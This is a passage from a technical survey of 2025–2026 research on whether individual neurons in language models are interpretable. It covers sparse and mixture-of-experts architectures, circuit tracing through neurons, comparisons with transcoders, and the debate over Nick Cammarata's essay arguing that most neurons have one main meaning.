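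They went on to label whole experts, and most labels predicted fairly well which text would activate an expert. But experts are not always the natural unit either. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to their layer's output on different kinds of text, then compared the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. Two samples from the same field, such as medicine, shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24 per cent. The neurons important for one field were spread over experts that also served other fields. This shows that neurons specialise, but not what any of them represents. A neuron might matter for medical text only because it helps to spell Latin words.

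### Experts that each write one number

In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, every active expert adds a full-length vector to the residual stream, so their outputs overlap. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had each expert write to a different coordinate of the stream. Their layer has 768 experts, one per coordinate, and the router selects 38 of them for each token. Each selected expert reads the whole stream, computes eight hidden activations and returns one number for its coordinate.

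They tried to read these output coordinates, not the hidden neurons. The output coordinates are special in this architecture, unlike in an ordinary MLP, because a separate small network computes each one.

A language model described each coordinate using passages that strongly activated it, then tested the description on new passages. The score measures how much better a coordinate's own description fits it than a description taken from another coordinate does.

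| Model | Score for output coordinates | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| Wide experts | 0.523 | 2.417 |

An SAE trained on the dense model's MLP outputs scored 0.489, so the new design's coordinates were about as readable as the SAE's learned features. The new design had a higher loss than the standard mixture of experts, which used only 3.3 per cent more computation per token. The standard mixture of experts' low score does not contradict the findings of Herbst and colleagues, because they probed hidden neurons.

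However, the dense model is a weak baseline. To equalise the computation, Mankash and colleagues gave its MLP only 455 hidden neurons, although an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The MLP's 768 outputs are combinations of those 455 numbers, so they cannot all vary independently, and some mixing occurs whatever the network learns.

They also tested what the coordinates do. Their model continues "A right angle is 90" with "degrees" and "A rectangle has four" with "sides". When they added the values of seven coordinates from the first prompt to the second, the prediction changed to "degrees".

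### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The most direct way to make neurons specialise is to provide many of them and let only a few be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token it keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero.

A language model graded 100 randomly chosen neurons. It described each neuron from the excerpts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new excerpts would activate it. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

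| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

Extra neurons alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

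Limiting neuron activity had not been enough to make single neurons readable in the networks of Bricken and colleagues, but their explanation depended on those networks having too few neurons. Features have less need to share neurons in a layer that has 8,192 of them and handles a vocabulary for small children.

Korznikov and colleagues then traced how the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could keep it high with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven were enough to keep 95 per cent of it, about 0.93. Some of the eleven, in the first layer, respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a named character and to hunger. Neurons in the last three layers pass on the prediction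 that a verb comes next and raise the probability of "eat" in particular.

Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate", and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". This supports the neuron's label, though that value is well outside its normal range. With all eleven neurons removed, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so the rest of the network can partly make up for their loss. The researchers repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

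At equal loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. The cost grows slowly as the limit tightens. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss $L$ roughly follows

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the stream and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Nobody knows whether this holds for models trained on more than children's stories.

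Because the model's neurons are known and mostly readable, they can also be used to check how well other methods recover a network's units. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of items and the correct limit on activity. The closest item in the SAE's dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with a neuron's output vector, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder's average was 0.709. Even under these favourable conditions, neither method fully recovered the units the network used.

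They also trained a narrower dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Readable and unreadable neurons can therefore carry out nearly the same computation, and a network's architecture and training partly determine which kind it has. The share of readable neurons in one network can't be assumed to hold for networks built differently, even if they learned from the same text and predict it equally well.

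## Circuits traced through ordinary neurons, 2025–2026

Most widely used language models were not trained to have readable neurons. Researchers tracing circuits in them usually worked with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar learned dictionaries, because they believed each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested this belief in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Without labelling any neurons, they counted how many a model needs for one behaviour and compared that with the number of SAE features needed.

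### Scoring a circuit

They used a benchmark that Samuel Marks and colleagues had designed for SAE features, which tests whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured $m$. They then did the reverse, fixing the neurons inside the circuit and leaving the rest alone. Two ratios summarise the results:

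$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

"None" means all neurons are fixed. Suppose $m$ is 5 for the intact model and 1 with every neuron fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so despite the name, lower completeness is better.

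Both measures are necessary because a network may have redundant groups of neurons. If two separate groups can each produce the right verb, either group alone has perfect faithfulness. But removing one group changes nothing while the other remains, so the removed group's completeness is also close to 1, which is a poor score. Only a circuit that contains both groups does well on both measures.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

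Arora and colleagues measured the MLP's hidden activations instead of its output, and this made the circuits they found in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. The vector that a neuron adds to the output generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need many of them to represent one neuron's contribution.

This closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. The rest came from a better way of choosing which neurons to include. Each benchmark item pairs a sentence with a version in which the subject's number is different, and a neuron's attribution is

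$$\text{attribution} = (a - a') \times \text{slope of } m$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are its activations on the two versions. A neuron that is equally active on both gets zero, however active it is.

The slope at one point can be a poor estimate of a neuron's total effect, and averaging it over many steps, as Dai and colleagues did, is slow and often imprecise in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used a rule called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a logistic factor. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so the slope is 0.88 and the input times the slope equals the output. With SiLU's true slope at that point, 1.09, the product would be 2.18, which is more than the output.

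Llama's neurons also multiply two numbers together, and each number would get credit for the whole product. If the numbers are 1.76 and 3, the activation is 5.28, but the credit would add up to 10.56. RelP therefore halves each number's share.

With this rule, a circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE circuits needed about the same number of features. A neuron used at two places in the sentence counts twice toward the 200. The benchmark also lets an SAE circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra component, while neurons have no such error.

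Two hundred neurons is a tiny part of the model but still a lot for a person to understand, and agreement is among the simpler things a language model does. There are also many more connections than neurons to understand. Reaching 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues took a harder test from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who had asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found learned features for the intermediate step, Texas. Arora's team looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

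Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which they called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant, sometimes a negative one. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model gave the capital of another state.

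The groups are easier to name than some of their members. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the example doesn't show that the other 234 can be understood.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a strong effect by itself. Its description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, this changed the answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This is better evidence than the choice of 23 neurons, because one neuron had the same kind of effect across many questions.

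### Neurons that add

Arora and colleagues also gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose attribution was high when the answer ended in a particular digit. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron distinguished answers ending in that digit from the others well. A neuron in layer 21 did this almost perfectly for answers ending in 1.

As a check, they searched for neurons sensitive to the remainder after dividing by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, the best neurons were close to chance. Only two neurons did clearly better, one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of five, as expected in a model that works in base ten.

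The automatic descriptions did not mention last digits. The one for the layer 21 neuron was about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, for answers ending in 7, had a description about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. That description is partly right, since both years end in 7, but a reader would not guess from it that the neuron helps with addition. Sums are probably too rare in ordinary text to appear among a neuron's top examples.

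Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied addition more closely in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), Feucht's team first learned which directions in layer 18 carry the result of an addition, then selected the 28 neurons whose output vectors align with those directions. The model uses the same mechanism for questions about hours, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, for instance, it can add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

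These neurons fall into groups whose activation repeats at different intervals, or periods, as the numbers grow. Neurons with different periods can together determine a digit. As a simplified example, suppose one neuron indicates whether the sum is odd, and another indicates its remainder after division by 5. If the sum is odd and the remainder is 2, the last digit must be 7. Each neuron has an exact meaning, though neither represents 7. Hinton and colleagues' coarse code located a dot in a similar way.

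### Two units in one neuron

Most recent open models have gated neurons like Llama's, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them, the gate, through SiLU or a similar function. When the gate's sum is well below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever the other sum is. For a neuron with gate weights (1, 0) and other weights (0, 1), the activations are:

| Input | Gate's sum | Other sum | Activation |
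|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

The neuron responds strongly to two inputs at right angles to each other, adding its output vector for the first and subtracting it for the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that real gated neurons behave much like this. Each neuron's two sets of weights are nearly at right angles, and strong positive and negative activations are about equally common.

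This design doesn't require the two signs to have related meanings, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count every neuron as two units, called poles, one for each sign. A layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 poles. The neuron that Choi and colleagues found for the East Coast and the Pacific Northwest is a mild example. Someone who wanted one label for the whole neuron might call it polysemantic, even if each pole has only one meaning.

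### Transcoder features that match neurons

By this time many circuit studies used transcoders. Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction it responds to in the layer's input, and a decoder, the vector it adds to the output. A pole also has both. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits once with transcoders and once with neurons, they often found what looked like the same component in both.

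They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same pole. Chance cannot explain a match that close. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, such as Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the best match among 20,480 random directions would rarely exceed 0.1.

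In a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9 per cent of one transcoder's dictionary but 64 per cent of its activations, because they activate far more often than other features. With the stricter cut-off of 0.7, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14 to 59 per cent across 13 publicly available transcoders and exceeded half in seven. Neuron features were usually less common in early layers.

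Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one pair with 262,000 features each, about 14,200 of the first transcoder's features matched a neuron, and 89 per cent of those reappeared in the second, compared with about 3 per cent of the rest. Many of the features that didn't match a neuron had also moved surprisingly little from their random starting directions. This suggests that much of a transcoder's dictionary depends on the random start rather than on the model it is meant to explain.

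But that pair kept a fixed number of active features per token, whereas in a second kind of transcoder each feature has its own threshold. One transcoder of this second kind, with the same dictionary size, had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 features that reappeared, so at least four-fifths of the stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these unmatched features. Most of the public transcoders they examined are of the second kind, so their statement that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong.

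Separate evidence indicates that neuron features are more faithful than the others. If a transcoder has learned how a layer works, a small change to the input should change its output in the same way as the layer's. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two patterns of change was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and 0.05 for all the others.

In transcoders for Llama's layer 18, only the features matching Feucht and colleagues' addition neurons strongly affected addition. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

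### Replacing a layer and copying it

If neurons are the better units, a few active neurons should be able to stand in for the whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active poles for each token, usually between 32 and 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ the new one, this is

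$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If a model gave two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and now gives both 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37.

At first the neurons did worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, and the divergence fell below that of the transcoders. The same happened in other models. The transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what a transcoder learns to copy does not affect the model's predictions.

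This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the linear map was partly trained to preserve the model's predictions and the transcoders were not. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per token carry most of the information needed for the predictions. It's less clear that transcoders would still do worse if they were trained the same way.

Transcoders detected word pairs such as "social security" much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder unit and the neuron in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair, then checked the text that activated each one most. This text contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for the transcoder and in none for the neurons, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent such terms with combinations of neurons. The figure was only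 21.7 per cent for another model's transcoder, so the advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. For neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, the figure was 20.1 per cent.

The same division appeared when they gave Gemma the Russian word for "red" to translate. The three neurons that responded in layer 22 were all polysemantic. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded more cleanly to red.

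They also tested how readable neurons are below their strongest activations. A language model saw ten excerpts for one unit and ten for another, and had to decide which of the two an eleventh excerpt came from. When all the excerpts came from the top of the activation range, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons. Judging a neuron by its top examples is an old weakness, and here it hides a disadvantage of neurons relative to transcoder features. A circuit that uses only strong activations may avoid the problem.

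### Groups found without choosing a task

To trace each of these circuits, researchers first chose a behaviour, such as agreement or addition. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to find groups of neurons without deciding in advance what they were for. Part of their reason for studying neurons directly was an essay by Nick Cammarata, also published by Goodfire.

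They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of each, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the slope of the top prediction's log probability with respect to that activation, ignored the sign, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that were selected together at least 8 standard deviations more often than expected by chance. For example, if one neuron is selected for 10,000 of a million texts and another for 20,000, they would be selected together about 200 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14. If they are selected together 400 times, the excess is about 14 standard deviations, so they are linked.

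Shilov and colleagues then used a standard algorithm to divide this network of links into tightly connected groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of all texts. Arora and colleagues had excluded 12 such neurons from their own circuits by hand, and at least three neurons are on both lists.

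Neurons that often appear together need not do anything together, so every group had to pass three tests on new text. The tests apply to some or all of the layers that the group spans:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Importance of the layers | All except the constantly active ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the constantly active ones | At most 0.2 |

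The second test rules out layers that don't matter, where any group would pass the third. A group passes on a particular text if removing it disrupts the prediction and removing the other neurons in those layers does not. The group is sufficient only in a narrow sense, since attention and all the other layers still work normally.

### Six neurons for "an"

The best-studied group has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "an", they make words that begin with a vowel more likely. The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

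Shilov and colleagues tested these neurons on 8,000 texts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the earlier test on them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually made almost no difference. They then removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four that are constantly active. The median divergence was only 0.053. Together, these results are strong evidence that a small group of neurons does a particular job.

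They also removed every combination of the six on 100 texts, with the other ordinary neurons in those layers already switched off:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Ablating these neurons one at a time would therefore miss all six, the problem Mozer and Smolensky had pointed out.

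Other groups have less redundancy. One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as a file name. Removing one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### One text in ten

Groups like these passed the tests on 10.3 per cent of new texts. To see how much of this was luck, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons between groups within each layer, then tested both real and shuffled groups in a separate run with a tenth as many texts. The real groups passed on 9.9 per cent of these texts and the shuffled groups on about 3 per cent. Some shuffled groups probably passed because they contained a neuron that matters a lot by itself, like the one in the copying group.

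A text counts towards the 10.3 per cent if a group of neurons accounts for what even one layer contributes to the prediction. The figure is 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. So the result doesn't mean that anyone can explain a tenth of the model's predictions. Nor does the model necessarily use larger or more diffuse sets of neurons for the other texts; the method covers only the last token and may fail to group neurons that work together.

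A language model classified 42 per cent of the groups as completing common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 per cent as suppressing a particular word. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 makes the word "fraction" less likely. Only about 4 per cent of the groups retrieve facts, copy from the text or compute. One of these is a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 used for addition.

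### What a group leaves open about its members

The four studies give good evidence that ordinary neurons can be useful for tracing circuits. For agreement, addition and the choice of a word after "an", a small number of neurons account for most of the MLP layers' contribution. However, this result is about groups, and it could hold even if every neuron in a group also had other functions. Each test measures whether the group matters only on texts where it is already likely to be involved, so it doesn't show what the same neurons do on other texts.

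Shilov and colleagues' method could easily miss such other jobs. At each level of detail, the algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, so a neuron that helps with both addition and dates is grouped under one or the other. Even the layer 14 neuron for vowels might respond to something quite different in French. Finding out would require starting from a single neuron and examining every input that activates it, including those that activate it only weakly, which circuit studies mostly leave out.

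## The claim that most neurons have one main meaning, October and November 2026

The circuit studies left open what a neuron does on all the other text that activates it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues with unusual confidence that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. He thinks researchers misread much of the evidence against this, including evidence he had helped to publish. He co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In* and launched OpenAI's effort to describe neurons automatically in 2023.

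Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire stands to gain if people believe neurons are readable, so checks by outsiders are especially valuable. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

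### Cats, cars and pool tables

The essay's most famous example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the image network that also contains the curve detectors. The neuron activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older reading that, as far as anyone could tell, these had no relevant feature in common, and training just happened to attach two unrelated features to one neuron.

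Cammarata had seen the images that activate this neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might detect. He decided that the answer was a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow towards a point.

Almost any two objects have some shape in common, so cats and cars alone can't show which of the two readings is right. The neuron's responses to other images are more useful. IBTimes UK reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

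| Image | Expected if the neuron detects cats and cars | Expected if it detects V shapes | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Active | Active | Active |
| V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Pool table (corner) | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Dobermann's face | Unclear | Unclear | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The flame and the pool table are good evidence for the new reading, because nobody would have predicted them from cats and cars. The dobermann is less helpful, because someone who knew only the label "V shape" might well have expected a response to a dog whose head breeders describe as a blunt wedge.

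Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The revised essay makes the more modest claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If the neuron responded only to the V shape, a V drawn on a blank page should activate it about as strongly as a cat does. Testing 4e:55 with drawn shapes and examining its incoming weights, as researchers had done with the curve detectors, would show how much of its response depends on the shape and how much on the animal or the car.

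Cammarata interprets more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 in a similar way. Each responds to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he can't understand a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without listing groups of nouns. This is sensible because English has thousands of words for objects and very few for poses. Elman and Zipser had the same difficulty with speech in 1988.

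### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls his general explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops, it comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another chain pictured in the essay runs from the Japanese character 崎 through "-saki" and the film director Miyazaki to Nausicaä, the heroine of one of his films.

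Superposition explains the same neurons differently. Under that account, a network short of neurons puts two features in one neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so a reader can learn almost nothing about one from the other. If recursive generalization is right, knowing one feature helps a reader work out the other. Under superposition, researchers also have to separate the network's features before they can study it, usually with a sparse autoencoder, whereas Cammarata thinks they can study the neurons directly.

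A chain of associations can connect almost anything. "DIY" suggests tools, tools suggest hammers, and hammers suggest hammerhead sharks, so a neuron for "iy" and sharks would also count as having one meaning with offshoots. The order in which the neuron learned its responses distinguishes a real chain from an invented one. If the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", copies of the network saved during training would show this. A chain that a person makes up afterwards has no reason to match that order.

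Some connections that look far-fetched are real. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing base64 code. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led him to "pr". Base64 turns each group of three characters into four, so "pre", "pri" and "pro" become "cHJl", "cHJp" and "cHJv". A network trained on enough base64 can learn that "cHJ" often stands for "pr", even though the strings look like gibberish to a person.

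The essay's most direct evidence against superposition comes from the last layer of InceptionV1. When researchers first studied that layer, they found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them are. The mixing disappeared without any added neurons, so a shortage of neurons is a poor explanation for it.

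But the result doesn't quite rule out crowding. Cammarata attributes the "overflow" in the later layers to problems with the old architecture, and the new one may reduce the load on a layer by spreading its work over others. Neurons close to the output may also be easy to name just because they follow the classes that the network learns to tell apart. Using a stricter test than whether a researcher finds a unit easy to interpret, Zimmermann and colleagues had found in 2023 that the newest image models seemed less readable than older ones.

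### Ninety per cent, seventy per cent and 1.7 per cent

The main result for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open-weight model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron separately and calls each one a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

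He also went back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he worked with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The newspaper compares this with the 1.7 per cent he had managed to interpret in 2023. All three numbers measure different things:

| Result | Units examined | What the number counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
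| 1.7% (2023) | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose short description predicted over half the variance in activation | GPT-4, through an automatic score |
| About 70% (2026) | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | Cammarata, with AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | Cammarata's preliminary audit |

The oldest figure, 1.7 per cent, is 5,203 neurons out of 307,200. The count of 5,203 appears in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The 2023 score was a correlation between real and predicted activations. The share of variance that a description explains is roughly the square of that correlation, so explaining half the variance takes a correlation of about 0.71.

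A neuron can reach that mark with two unrelated meanings. The invented neuron for snow and wool had the description "words about snow", which missed half of what the neuron responded to but still scored 0.73. Since 0.73² is about 0.53, the neuron would have counted among the 1.7 per cent. A neuron with one clear meaning would have failed if GPT-4 didn't notice the meaning or described it clumsily. So the old figure shows how often the AI tools of 2023 could write a short description that predicted a neuron well, not how many neurons have one meaning.

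In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which changes the model as well as the measure. The 70 per cent figure at least comes from the same model. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

This calculation leaves out the larger uncertainty, which is how generously the judge interprets "one main meaning". A fair comparison would score new descriptions of the same neurons with the 2023 method. If far more than 1.7 per cent passed, the improvement would come from better descriptions rather than a different standard.

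Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage. A neuron that responds to snow with positive values and tax law with negative ones counts as two poles with one meaning each, although many people would call the neuron polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski had a good reason to count poles, but their 90 per cent is a share of poles, not neurons. If one pole's clarity were independent of the other's, both would be clear in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of neurons.

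Another difficulty is that the audit has no category for neurons with two unrelated jobs. Its categories are one main job, two related jobs and not yet understood. Cammarata argues that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation for it yet, and the "pr" neuron gives his argument some support. But without a category for unrelated jobs, any arbitrary mixtures must be among the 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood, unless the judge saw a relationship where there was none. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the judge decided which jobs were related.

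### The first replies

Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability. An employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, congratulated Cammarata on what might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Ball was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, warning that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

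Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that half his feed was giving the essay extravagant praise while researchers in the field were calling it "fine". One of those researchers was Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, answered with a sceptical parable. He seemed to Mowshowitz to have become slightly less pessimistic.

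The 30 October revision partly answers Nanda. It accepts that the neuron detects both cats and cars, as the old reading claimed, and defends only the claim that the two share a neuron for a reason. Cammarata had already proposed in the essay that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should think of them as belonging together. He and Nanda may therefore agree on how many kinds of input activate a neuron but disagree on whether to call it polysemantic.

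### Descriptions that fit by luck

A looser standard also makes it easier to find a description that fits by chance. Suppose that a candidate description has a 30 per cent chance of fitting any one image. The chance that it fits ten images in a row is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about 6 in a million. That looks like strong evidence until we ask how many candidates the researcher considered. Out of a million possible descriptions, about six would fit all ten images by luck. Nobody consciously goes through a million descriptions, but a person who looks at a grid of pictures rejects most of the obvious ones without noticing, and an AI system can work through a great many. The remedy is to fix the description and try it on new images. A description that fitted the first ten by luck has only a 6 in a million chance of fitting another ten.

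A second check is to apply the same audit to random directions, which are random combinations of neurons. In BERT, people had found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so an audit result of 90 per cent for neurons means little without this comparison.

Both checks appear in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, published on 10 November. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, includes baselines for random directions and tests its neuron descriptions in several ways. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, add that the model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and that the descriptions can be used to predict and simulate strong activations.

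The tests catch different mistakes. In detection, a judge uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the neuron. In simulation, the judge predicts the neuron's activations, as in 2023. In input synthesis, the judge writes new text that should activate the neuron. The description "words about snow" would score very well on input synthesis even for the neuron that also responds to wool, because every new sentence about snow would activate it. Detection and simulation could reveal that the description leaves out wool, but only if some of the texts mentioned it.

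### Asking how the network uses a neuron

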